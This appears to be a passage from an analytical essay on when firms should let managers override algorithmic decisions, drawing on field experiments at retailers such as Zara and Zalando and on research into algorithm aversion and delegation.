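In the profitable case, 95 of her 135 overrides are mistakes, but her good overrides are worth more than three times what her bad ones cost. A firm that judged her by the percentage of overrides that turned out well would take away her right to override, even though that right earns it money. The firm has to measure the size of the gains and losses as well as their number.

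The firm can also change how often she uses her private information and how often she makes mistakes. Suppose it makes her write down a reason for each override, and as a result she acts on her private information 70% of the time instead of 80% but makes mistakes in only 5% of the other decisions. The gain falls to €3.50 and the loss to about €1.43, so the surplus rises from €1.15 to about €2.08, before subtracting the cost of writing the reasons. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement between people, in which reversing a decision is so difficult for a superior that they do it only when a lot is at stake.

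A manager may also override too rarely, because she bears the effort and the firm gets most of the benefit. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who chooses between accepting an AI's answer and working out her own. She accepts the AI's answer unless her own would be more accurate by more than the cost of her effort divided by the sum of her reward for being right and her penalty for being wrong. Suppose she would be right 90% of the time and the AI 80%. If the effort costs her €2, and she gains €5 for a right answer and loses €5 for a wrong one, the threshold is 20 percentage points, so she accepts the AI's answer. If a wrong answer leaves the firm €100 worse off than a right one, her extra accuracy would have been worth €10 to it on average.

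The figures here do not show how often managers override well or badly, which would have to be measured. The rule also uses averages, so it is little help in judging rare failures large enough to threaten the firm.

### Which cases to hand to the software

A firm can do better than the simple rule if it knows which decisions the manager is likely to improve, though these are hard to identify. Suppose the firm lets her override only 200 of the 1,000 decisions, and these include 40 of the 50 in which she has useful information. At the original rates, her overrides gain the firm €3,200 and lose it €480, so the surplus is €2,720 instead of €1,150. She also has only a fifth as many decisions to review.

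Agarwal and colleagues divided up the statements in their fact-checking experiment according to the AI's confidence. If an AI's probabilities are accurate, 95% of the statements it rates 95% likely to be true are true. If people who see that rating classify fewer than 95% of those statements correctly, the firm should have the AI classify them without human review. A perfectly rational person who saw the rating would never do worse than the rating alone, so accuracy would be no reason to automate.

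The participants did do worse when the AI was confident, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The best policy automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones. Telling people the AI's rating in those uncertain cases added almost nothing. The researchers estimated the accuracy of five policies from a first round of the experiment, and all five estimates were within 1.6 percentage points of the results in a second round.

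The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026, without running a new experiment on people. The best policy still gave people some of the statements, but far fewer, and it was barely more accurate than automating everything.

This is a warning for firms whose staff see roughly the same facts as the software, but it applies less when staff have private information, because the participants were members of the public checking statements they could look up. In the week of the street fair, the ordering software may be as confident as usual, since nothing in its data has changed. A firm that automated all confident orders would then place that week's order without giving the manager a chance to correct it.

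How much a person adds therefore depends on how much her information overlaps with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that a person who combined the two perfectly would always add something, so automation would never be best. But people may count the same fact twice. If sales rose by 20 cartons last week, the software's order may already include 20 more, and a manager who also noticed the rise might add another 20. When people make this kind of mistake, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than the person does with or without its help. The AI only has to be more capable than the person if the overlap is severe, but it needs a bigger lead if the overlap is smaller.

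The manager could also choose which cases to hand over, because she knows when she has private information. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies people who look at the facts available to them and either act or hand the decision to a machine without reviewing its choice. It shows that the machine that performs best alone may be a poor one to delegate to.

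Suppose a fair adds 80 cartons to the right order in one week out of ten, and the software has no data on fairs. If its designer wants the lowest average squared error (the measure Greenwood and colleagues use), the software should add eight cartons to every order. But if the manager places the order herself in fair weeks, the extra eight cartons are a mistake in every other week. The designer should then leave the fair weeks out of the training data, which makes the software less accurate overall but more accurate in the weeks when the manager uses it. When there are many overlapping facts, the best design can be very hard to compute.

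Handing over some decisions also takes much less trust than handing over all of them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people routinely delegate to agents whose values differ from theirs, such as financial advisers who charge fees their clients would rather not pay. A person willing to delegate every decision needs total trust in the agent's beliefs if they share the same values, and near-perfect alignment if they don't. A shop owner may sensibly let software order oat milk but not decide which products to sell.

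The division need not be permanent. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority as evidence about it accumulates. A chain of shops could start by allowing overrides on every product and recording both the software's figure and the manager's. Later sales would usually show which figure was closer, and the chain could then stop allowing overrides on products where they had lost money.

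### When the software gets the manager's information

Overrides become less worthwhile as the software gets more of the manager's information, because *q* falls. With the original figures, they lose money once *q* drops below about 3.6%, even if her time is free. For the shop, connecting the ordering software to the council's calendar of events might lower *q* that far. But the remaining cases may matter more. If *q* falls to 1% and each good override is worth €1,000, the gain is €8.00 per decision and the loss only €2.97.

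Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) apply a similar argument to whole firms in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. In their example, the manager of a franchised café learns what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If nobody else can hold that knowledge, the café does better when she owns the shop and its ovens, because she then has a stronger incentive to keep learning. If AI can turn her knowledge into data that headquarters can own, this advantage disappears, and the benefits of coordinating many cafés favour central control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and less autonomy for local managers, and consider the early evidence largely consistent with this. Their argument concerns AI much more powerful than ordering software. It also predicts that control will move to headquarters, which might still leave decisions to people.

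It also matters whether the information depends on the manager's effort. The council will publish its calendar whether she or the software orders the oat milk. But if she learns about demand by chatting to stallholders, she may stop once the software places the orders, and the software would then lose the information that had made it good enough to take over.

She may also withhold what she knows. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from her superior's is better off withholding information that would make the superior's research easier, because a better-informed superior will overrule her more often. A manager who suspects that the information she enters will help software replace her has a similar reason to withhold it.

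Keeping a manager's formal right to decide may not solve the problem. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still approve the decision. Suppose software picks three suppliers out of 40 and the manager must choose one of them. If she knows a fourth is better but can't add it to the list, the firm can't use her knowledge, and she has little reason to look for a better supplier next time.

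## What managers do when they can override the algorithm

Whether a firm gains by letting managers override its software depends on how often their overrides improve on the software's decisions, and by how much. Studies inside firms have found mixed results. Merchants' overrides cut profit by almost 6% at one car-parts retailer, but merchants' changes to the software's forecasts raised profit by almost 5% at a spare-parts chain.

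Most of these studies predate 2025, and the software in them is narrow. It uses statistics on past cases to forecast demand, recommend a price or rate a job applicant. The most recent study, from 2025, tested an inventory algorithm rather than a language model. The results are therefore better evidence of how managers behave than of how much they would need to correct a newer AI system.

### Old habits at Zara

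Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. Every week, one manager per country decides how far to cut prices. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes how managers did this before they had software to help. They usually cut a price if, at the current rate of sales, some stock would be left when the sale ended. They also liked to merge groups of products under a single price. Company rules did not let a merged group split again, so each merger left fewer prices to set.

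In 2008 Zara adopted software that forecast demand and recommended markdowns to maximize revenue. That goal can conflict with selling everything. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left. At €20 it will sell 60 by the end of the sale and take €1,200. At €10 it will sell all 100 and take €1,000. The software would keep the price at €20, while a manager who followed the old rule of selling everything would cut it to €10.

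In a pilot in two countries, Zara's software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The company then introduced it gradually in its other countries but left the final decision to the managers. Because their pay rose with the revenue they brought in, Zara expected them to follow the software's recommendations voluntarily.

In the winter sale of 2010, managers responsible for countries where Zara owned the shops accepted 61.0% of the software's recommended prices, and managers at franchise companies accepted only 46.4%. Both groups more often went below the recommended price than above it. In a given week, the median markdown the software recommended was zero, and the median managers chose was about 20%.

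The overrides followed the old rule closely. In countries with Zara's own shops, each extra week that a group of products would take to sell out raised the chance of an override by about 0.9 percentage points. Each extra price that a manager had to set within a product line raised it by 2.6 points, which suggests that managers were still merging groups to save work. Franchise managers, by contrast, were slightly more likely to accept the software's prices when they had more of them to set.

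Zara responded by changing the managers' screen, which until then had emphasised stock and speed of sales, as the old reports did. In 2011 it added the measure the software was maximising, which was clearance revenue divided by the value of the initial stock at full price. This had no significant effect. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week a year earlier. Acceptance among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own shops. A manager can't easily judge a revenue score of, say, 43 without knowing that she had reached 47 by the same week last year.

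The franchise managers who had followed the software least changed the most. Acceptance rose by 15 points in the bottom quarter of managers and fell by almost 5 in the top quarter. Some of this narrowing may be chance, since a manager with an unusually low rate in one season will tend to be closer to average in the next. Zara also made both changes everywhere at once, so the researchers could only compare franchises with Zara's own shops. The managers of those shops had helped to improve the screen, so they are an imperfect comparison group.

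This evidence doesn't show how much the overrides cost, because the pilot measured the gain from introducing the software, not the loss each time a manager rejected its advice. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who overrode the software more often earned less revenue. But they may have overridden it more often because the sale in their country was already going badly, so the overrides may not have caused the lower revenue.

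### Why overridden decisions are a misleading sample

Managers choose which decisions to override, so those decisions already differ from the rest. Suppose a shop's ordering software is usually wrong by 10 cartons of oat milk, but by 80 in weeks with a street fair. The manager overrides it only in those weeks and cuts the error to 30 cartons. A firm that compared her orders with the software's orders in other weeks would find hers three times as far off, and might take away her right to override.

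The comparison can also make a manager's overrides look helpful when they are not. Suppose another manager changes only the orders for steady products, raising the error from 5 cartons to 8, and accepts the software's orders for erratic products, which are off by 20. Her overridden orders look much more accurate than the ones she accepted, although every override made the order worse.

A firm can largely avoid the problem with forecasts by keeping the software's original figure and comparing both it and the manager's revision with later sales. It can't do this with prices or hiring. A shop that sells a coat at €10 never learns how many it would have sold that week at €20, and an employer that turns down an applicant never learns how long that person would have stayed.

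In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied data on a job test from 15 firms that hired people for similar low-skilled service work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated each of them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

The test contained useful information. After a firm introduced it, new workers stayed about 25% longer. That matters because half of those who leave the job do so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

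Recruiters still made many exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. Comparing the workers hired this way with the others would be misleading, because a recruiter might hire a yellow applicant only after an outstanding interview. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared recruiters. Those who make more exceptions should end up with better workers if recruiters make exceptions only when they know something useful. Worse workers would mean that bias or mistakes account for some of the exceptions.

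To measure this, the researchers counted every pair in which a recruiter hired one applicant and passed over another with a better rating, then divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. Suppose four green and four yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each colour. She passed over three green applicants for the yellow one, which makes three pairs. Hiring two yellow applicants would have made eight, so her exception rate is 37.5%.

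The average exception rate was 22%. Recruiters with higher rates hired workers who left sooner, even compared with colleagues hiring at the same location. At the firms that also recorded output per hour, the researchers found no evidence that exceptions led to more productive workers, so recruiters were probably not accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

Nobody assigned the exceptions at random, however, and the data leave out job offers that applicants refused. If an office hires a yellow applicant because all the green ones refused its offers, the hire still counts as an exception. Such an office may also be an unpleasant place to work, where staff leave early regardless of who hired them. Comparing recruiters at the same location removes much of this problem, but one recruiter may still get weaker green applicants or more refusals than another. Even if recruiters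 who make many exceptions do worse than those who make few, that doesn't show that a firm should forbid all exceptions.

### Blocking overrides at random

A firm can get a clearer answer by letting managers propose overrides as usual and then blocking some at random. The online fashion retailer Zalando did this twice, and *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

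Zalando's software sets a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country. The resulting price takes effect unless a manager overrides it, which is level 3 control. The managers each specialized in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and could only lower prices. They overrode about 7% of daily prices, and these overrides accounted for about 15% of revenue.

The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk, Zalando included only the less promising half of the proposed overrides, ranked by how the forecast profit margin at the manager's price compared with that at the software's price. The managers didn't know about the experiment, so they had no reason to change what they proposed.

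Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%. When the researchers split the products into two groups by predicted quality, one group was making a profit with the overrides and the other a loss. Total profit with the overrides was therefore probably small, which makes the percentage increase look large.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group. On the products that managers had wanted to change, revenue fell by 38%, but the change in profit was not statistically significant. Blocking the more promising half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the less promising half appeared to raise it, as in the first experiment, though this time the increase could have been due to chance.

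One reason for the harmful overrides was that managers always proposed the same discount in every country. A manager who cuts the price of a jacket because it is selling badly in Germany also cuts it in Italy, where it may be selling well at full price. When Zalando blocked the overrides, prices for the same product varied more between countries.

The good overrides are harder to explain, because a forecast by Zalando's own software helped pick out the best ones. That forecast should have been little help if managers improved prices only by using facts that the software lacked. Huelden and colleagues point to the limits that Zalando places on its software, such as a maximum weekly price change, which managers can exceed. Some of the profitable overrides may therefore have been price cuts that the software would also have made without those limits.

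Both experiments were much shorter than a fashion season. Managers sometimes cut prices because they expect to be left with too much stock. Two weeks is too short to learn whether products that didn't sell at the higher price later needed a deeper discount. Zalando may therefore have gained less from blocking overrides than the first experiment suggests.

A retailer of replacement car parts used a similar design to test decisions about which products its shops should stop stocking. Its software flagged products for removal, and merchants, the staff who manage the product range, could choose to keep them. For each product in the test, the retailer followed the software's recommendation in about 15% of shops, chosen at random, and the merchant's decision in the rest. Because the test compares the same product under both arrangements, the merchants' choice of which recommendations to reject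 doesn't bias the comparison.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants' overrides of the software reduced profitability by 5.77%. The merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones.

Private information is a plausible explanation for the difference. A part for a recent car model has a short sales history, and a merchant may know that thousands of those cars are about to need their first repairs. For an older part, the software has years of sales data and the merchant has less to add. She may also be reluctant to drop a product that used to sell well. The experiment can't separate these reasons. The average result also depends on the retailer's mix of products, so a chain with many more new products might have gained from the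 same merchants' overrides.

### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found the opposite at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could revise the software's demand forecast before the software used it to manage stock. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than when the chain relied on the software alone.

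The *Web Appendix* by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele reports that the merchants' override rate for established products was about 80%, with an average change of 13% to 17%. A high override rate is therefore not enough to show that managers are doing harm.

The fifth of products that had earned the highest gross margin in the previous year accounted for 97% of the gain, and the top tenth alone accounted for about two-thirds. In some of the low-margin groups, the merchants' changes lost a little money. The merchants may have taken more care where more money was at stake. They also added much more profit on growing products than on established ones, which matches the result for car parts.

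Kesavan and colleagues also worked out when a merchant's changes make forecasts more accurate. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast, meaning the forecast minus actual demand, and let η be the amount that the merchant adds. The error in her revised forecast is ε + η, which has a variance of

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

If her changes are unrelated to the software's errors, the covariance is zero and she only adds noise. To reduce the variance, she must tend to lower the forecasts that are too high and raise the ones that are too low, which makes the covariance negative. Her changes must also not be too large. If the software's forecast is 20 units too high, taking off 10 halves the error, but taking off 50 makes the forecast 30 units too low. The variance falls exactly when cov(ε, η) is less than −½var(η).

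At the spare-parts chain, the merchants' changes had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the software's errors of −2,065. The changes therefore reduced the variance of the error by about 1,770, removing considerably more noise than they added. But a manager with real private information can still make forecasts less accurate overall if she also changes many of them on a hunch. And more accurate forecasts don't guarantee more profit, because some errors cost more than others.

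The two parts experiments also differed in that merchants rejected the software's conclusion in the earlier one, but in the later one corrected a single input and left the rest of the calculation to the software. A merchant who expected a part to sell better could therefore use that knowledge without working out how much stock to hold. This may be a better way to use what managers know, but neither experiment compared the two arrangements. Merchants may also just be bad at choosing which products to drop.

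Older research on forecasting is less favourable to managers. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, studied a pharmaceutical company over 15 years. Its managers believed they used their forecasting software extensively, but they overrode most of its forecasts. This took a lot of their time and often made the forecasts less accurate. Such frequent intervention isn't unusual. In a 2007 survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, company forecasters had on average changed 67% of their statistical forecasts, either by adjusting them or by averaging them with their own judgment. Only 44% said they checked how much this improved accuracy.

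The size and direction of an adjustment both seem to matter. Fildes and several co-authors examined adjustments at four supply-chain companies in 2009. About a third changed the forecast by less than 10%. Changes this small are unlikely to reflect important news and can't do much damage, but they use up managers' time. Upward adjustments improved accuracy far less than downward ones, partly because managers raised forecasts out of optimism, without evidence.

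Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite the 2009 study, where only large adjustments helped, and work in another setting where only small departures from the prescribed policy did. Large adjustments probably helped in the 2009 study because of the reasons planners had for making them. A planner who hears that a hospital group will order 5,000 extra packs makes a large change, while one who feels the forecast is a bit low adds 3%. Telling the second planner to add 30% instead would make a bad adjustment worse.

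*Against Your Better Judgment?*, which draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, advises firms to limit adjustments. At the spare-parts chain, limiting adjustments on all products would have lost most of the gain, but limiting them only on low-margin products would have saved merchants' time with almost no loss.

### Private information or habit

If managers override because they have information the software lacks, their overrides should do best where it has little data. The results for growing products in both car parts experiments fit this well. Overrides made out of habit should follow the rule managers used before they had the software, as overrides did at Zara. The same manager can override for both reasons. The merchants who improved on the software for new car parts worked for the same retailer, under the same rules, as those who did worse than it on old ones.

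Neither explanation fits a third pattern, found at a pharmacy chain in China. Its headquarters had set prices using software and past sales. From September to December 2018, it let the managers of ten shops set the prices of 48 over-the-counter drugs within fixed ranges, hoping they would use what they knew about local customers and competitors.

For two months the managers hardly used their new power. They then raised prices by 5.7% on average, mainly on expensive drugs, and unit sales fell by 7.5%. According to *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, revenue fell significantly. The losses were concentrated in shops with few competitors nearby and among less experienced managers.

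Old pricing habits can't explain this, because headquarters had previously made nearly all the pricing decisions. The researchers suggest that the managers focused on the price they could see and gave too little weight to the customers they would lose. Gies College of Business (2024) describes follow-up laboratory experiments in which participants also tended to raise prices. They raised them less when demand information was on the screen from the start than when they had to click a button to get it.

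Profit can rise even when revenue falls, though. A shop that buys a drug for 60 yuan a pack and sells 100 packs at 100 yuan each makes a profit of 4,000 yuan. If it raises the price by 5.7% and sells 7.5% fewer packs, its revenue falls from 10,000 yuan to about 9,780, but its profit rises to about 4,230. The chain may still have disliked the higher prices because it had positioned itself as a low-price retailer. The study was small, and it compared the 48 drugs with similar ones in the same shops rather than with a randomly chosen control group.

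How often managers override an algorithm is a poor guide to why they do it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a consumer-electronics company whose staff overrode an inventory tool more than 80% of the time, about the same rate as the merchants who made money for the spare-parts chain. The rate also depends on how the firm sets up the decision. Zalando's managers changed about 7% of prices, while Zara's changed 39% in countries with its own shops and 54% at franchises. At Zalando, the software's price took effect unless a manager changed it, and an average product category contained about 39,000 products, so a manager could have considered only a small fraction of them. Zara's managers confirmed prices every week for a couple of hundred groups of products.

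Misaligned pay probably did not cause the overrides at Zara or the price rises at the pharmacies. Zara's managers earned more when revenue rose, and the pharmacy managers earned part of their pay as a commission on their shop's revenue, so any decision that reduced revenue also reduced their own pay.

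## Distrust of algorithms, blame and the wish to keep control

If pay doesn't explain why managers such as Zara's hold on to decisions, the reason may be that they distrust algorithms or fear for their careers. Managers are sometimes right to keep a decision, for example when they know about a street fair that isn't in the software's data, or when their records show that the software orders badly. In an experiment, researchers can remove these reasons and see whether people still refuse to delegate. Many do refuse, mainly after they have watched the algorithm make mistakes or when the alternative is their own judgment.

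### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical formulas did better than experts who weighed the facts in their heads. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes this work and a later analysis of 136 studies, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average.

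*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) quotes a passage by Daniel Kahneman in which clinical psychologists react with "hostility and disbelief". Logg and colleagues add that researchers relied on stories like this one for decades before anyone tested whether people really distrust algorithms. Such stories are weak evidence, because even if algorithms are 10% better on average, an expert may still be right to disagree in some cases.

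### After an algorithm makes a mistake

Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is known to do better. Dietvorst and his co-authors tested for it by asking 361 people to act as business school admissions officers and predict how real students had ranked in their class. Participants knew that a statistical model also predicted the ranks from the same application data, so they had no private information to justify overruling it.

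Some participants first did 15 practice cases that showed them the model's errors, their own errors, or both. Others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus was $1 for each forecast, out of ten, that came within five percentiles of the truth.

The model's predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' by 27. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model, compared with $1.38 by betting on themselves. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. They were also less confident in it, rating their confidence at about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those who had not seen the results. Seeing their own larger mistakes had no significant effect on their confidence in themselves.

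A run of bad forecasts from a good model shows that the task is hard, so it should make people doubt their own forecasts too, even if it is also reasonable for them to lose some confidence in a model they expected to be almost perfect. Across the five studies, some participants saw both the model's results and their own. The model did better in 83% of these cases, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it. The pattern also held in a task about airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice the model's.

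A shop manager who sees the software order 30 cartons too many should ask how far off her own order would have been. She can only know if she wrote down her figure before looking at the software's.

### The effect of being able to adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a working paper whose revised version appeared in a journal in 2018, Dietvorst and his co-authors then looked for a way to make people less reluctant to use algorithms. In one experiment, 288 people predicted how school pupils had ranked on a maths test, knowing that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

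The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a second experiment on the same task, 47% chose it when they could change nothing, 71% when they could move its forecasts by up to five or up to ten percentiles, and 68% when the limit was two. Those who chose the model also adjusted its forecasts by less than they were allowed to, moving them by five percentiles on average when the limit was ten.

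Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can be worth a small loss of accuracy if it persuades more of them to use the model. Suppose people's own forecasts miss by 25 percentiles and the model's by 17.5. If 47% use the model unchanged, the average error is about 21.5. If 68% use it and they all make every forecast worse by the full two percentiles, the average error is still slightly lower, at about 21.3.

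Larger adjustments can cancel the benefit. In the airline task, one group could replace ten of the model's 20 forecasts with any figure they liked. In this group, 77% chose the model, compared with 47% of people who could change nothing, but the group's forecasts were no more accurate than theirs.

A tight limit also prevents people from making large changes when they're needed. If the shop's manager could change the software's order by at most ten cartons, she couldn't add the 40 she needs for the street fair.

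Letting people adjust an algorithm doesn't always make them more willing to use it. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which managers could use an algorithm to rate staff. When the algorithm gave a low rating, letting managers adjust how it computed the score made them more likely to use it, but letting them change the final score did not. The forecasters in the earlier experiments were judging strangers, and they chose whether to use the algorithm before seeing any of the forecasts that would count. A manager looking at a low score for someone on her own team has a particular result to object to, and she can change the number without learning how the algorithm computed it.

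### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and her colleagues found that people favored advice from algorithms, the opposite of aversion. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study.

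The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then 152 had moved nine of the 20 pounds between the first guess and the advice, or 45%. That was the average when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, compared with 30% when it was labelled as other people's. Forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction gave similar results. The team also asked for predictions of the romantic attraction result from 119 academic researchers, who expected people to prefer human advice.

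These findings are compatible with those of Dietvorst and his co-authors, because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. People in Dietvorst's experiments who hadn't seen the model's results didn't avoid it either.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it replaces. Logg and her colleagues reused the airline task with two groups, and 88% of the first group chose the algorithm over another participant, while 66% of the second chose it over themselves. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be overconfidence, which would make people reject a colleague's advice as well.

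Experts were less receptive to advice than the public in an experiment by Logg's team, which gave four estimation and forecasting tasks to 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals largely ignored advice from both people and algorithms. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. The two groups also differed in age, sex and many other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that expertise made the professionals less receptive.

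A shop manager with new ordering software has more in common with the people who resisted algorithms than with those who accepted them, because she makes forecasts for a living, compares the software with her own judgment and sees its mistakes every week. Managers therefore probably distrust algorithms more often than the general public does.

The type of decision matters too. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors, combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations on average, when they saw it as more capable than a person and didn't think the case needed individual treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred a person by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people prefer AI, and therapy and job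 interviews as examples where they prefer a person.

On this account, people should accept software for ordering stock more readily than for hiring. But according to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated how capable the AI seemed and how personal each task was. A manager may see her own work differently. If she thinks her shop's customers are unlike any others, she may feel that even an order for oat milk needs individual attention.

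People may avoid an algorithm because they believe it is worse or because they dislike algorithms. Evidence that it performs well should change the belief, but the dislike might persist. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates these two possibilities with an online experiment in which people judged answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023) also found no aversion when young adults chose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. The participants cared about returns and had no strong preference about who or what produced them.

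Similarly, patients preferred a human provider to an AI only when the two had equal records, and preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) report this in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, which re-examines data that other researchers had taken as proof that patients always prefer a human.

In the experiment in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, participants avoided the algorithm more often when the decision had more serious consequences. High stakes are a good reason to check an algorithm's record more carefully, but not to choose a person who is more likely to fail, unless the algorithm's failures, though rarer, are much larger.

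Most of this research is about forecasting formulas or AI systems from before 2026. With newer systems, distrust may not be the main problem. In July 2026, Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group published a study of how managers supervise AI agents. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, managers who thought of an AI as a coworker reviewed its work less carefully than those who thought of it as software.

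### Buying a machine or hiring a person

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum compared a decision about an object with one about a person in AICPA & CIMA's *Algorithm Aversion in Internal Investment Decision-Making* (2025). Participants played a manager at an invented company, some buying a machine and others hiring an employee, and had five minutes to choose one of three options. Two of the researchers, Tom Gubini and Svenja Marsula, describe the method in FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions*.

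The researchers made the two decisions as similar as they could. Each option had a name, a picture and scores on five comparable criteria, such as annual cost and how long the machine would last or the candidate would stay. Participants could pay a small fee to see which option an algorithm recommended, but they made the final choice themselves. Their pay depended on how suitable the chosen option was.

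About 50% of the people buying a machine asked for the algorithm's advice, but only about 20% of those hiring a person did. Both groups had objective criteria, so the difference probably has more to do with how people think about hiring than with the information they had. This fits the meta-analysis, in which people wanted human judgment for cases that seemed individual.

Explaining the algorithm's general benefits raised the figure for hiring almost to the level for buying a machine, where the explanation made no difference. A more technical explanation helped less.

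But the successful explanation told participants that the company's management considered it advantageous to ask for the algorithm's advice, and gave five reasons. Participants may have asked because they understood the algorithm better, or because they knew what the imaginary company's managers wanted. A firm could test which of these matters by giving the same five reasons without mentioning management.

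Almost 80% of those who asked for the advice took it into account in some way, but the experiment didn't test whether they would have delegated the decision.

### A pricing game with optional delegation

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), Normann, Rulié and colleagues studied full delegation among competing firms. They had 300 people in two German laboratories act as firms and let two-thirds of them use a pricing algorithm.

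In each market, two firms sold the same product, which cost nothing to produce, to 60 simulated customers. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5 every round. All the customers bought from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices were equal, but none would pay more than 4. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120. If one cut its price to 3 while the other stayed at 4, it earned 180 and its rival earned nothing.

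After every round there was a 95% chance of another one, so a firm that undercut its rival had to expect retaliation. Everyone played five of these repeated games, and the researchers drew new pairs at random for each one.

The algorithm had learned to collude by playing against other algorithms in simulations. Colluding here means keeping prices high without any agreement. The algorithm started at a price of 4 and stayed there as long as both firms charged 4. If the rival undercut it, the algorithm charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4. Undercutting would therefore earn the rival less over two rounds, 210 (180 and then 30) instead of the 240 from charging 4 twice.

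The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 100. The first group set all prices without help. The second group chose at the start of each game whether to let the algorithm set all their prices until the game ended (level 5 control). The third group could choose to receive the algorithm's price as a recommendation and change it in any round (level 2).

The participants had good reason to trust the algorithm. They read in the instructions that it was designed to maximise their long-run profit, and they saw there how it had performed in an earlier experiment. They also practised against it.

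| | No algorithm | Full delegation | Recommendation with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share using the algorithm | – | 53% | 82% |
| Average market price in the last game | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Profit per round when both firms used it | – | 120 | 69 |

People used the algorithm much more when they could override it, as in Dietvorst's forecasting tasks. Use fell over the five games whether or not they could override it. In the first game, full delegation raised the average market price to 3.2, compared with 2.5 in the group without an algorithm. By the last game, the group without an algorithm had the highest prices, because those participants had gradually learned to keep prices up.

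Under full delegation, prices fell because often only one of the two firms delegated. When both did, the price stayed at 4. But in about half the markets, the algorithm faced a person. In 44 of these 127 markets, the person undercut the algorithm, charged 1 in the next round to end the punishment, and then undercut it again. Repeating this cycle exactly would earn the person 105 per round, less than the 120 from cooperating, but would leave the delegating firm with only 15.

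Normann and colleagues conclude that these people wanted to beat their opponent, even at a cost to themselves. Firms that had delegated earned an average of 21 per round against such a rival, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets. Participants who had delegated and faced such a rival were less willing to delegate in later games.

Prices fell when people received recommendations, because they followed the advice selectively. They often charged less than 4 when the algorithm recommended 4. When it recommended 1 as a punishment, they charged more in 32% to 43% of cases, depending on the game. But the algorithm would not recommend 4 again until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, so people who tried to soften the punishment made it last longer. In markets where only one firm used the algorithm, the punishment lasted about three rounds on average instead of one.

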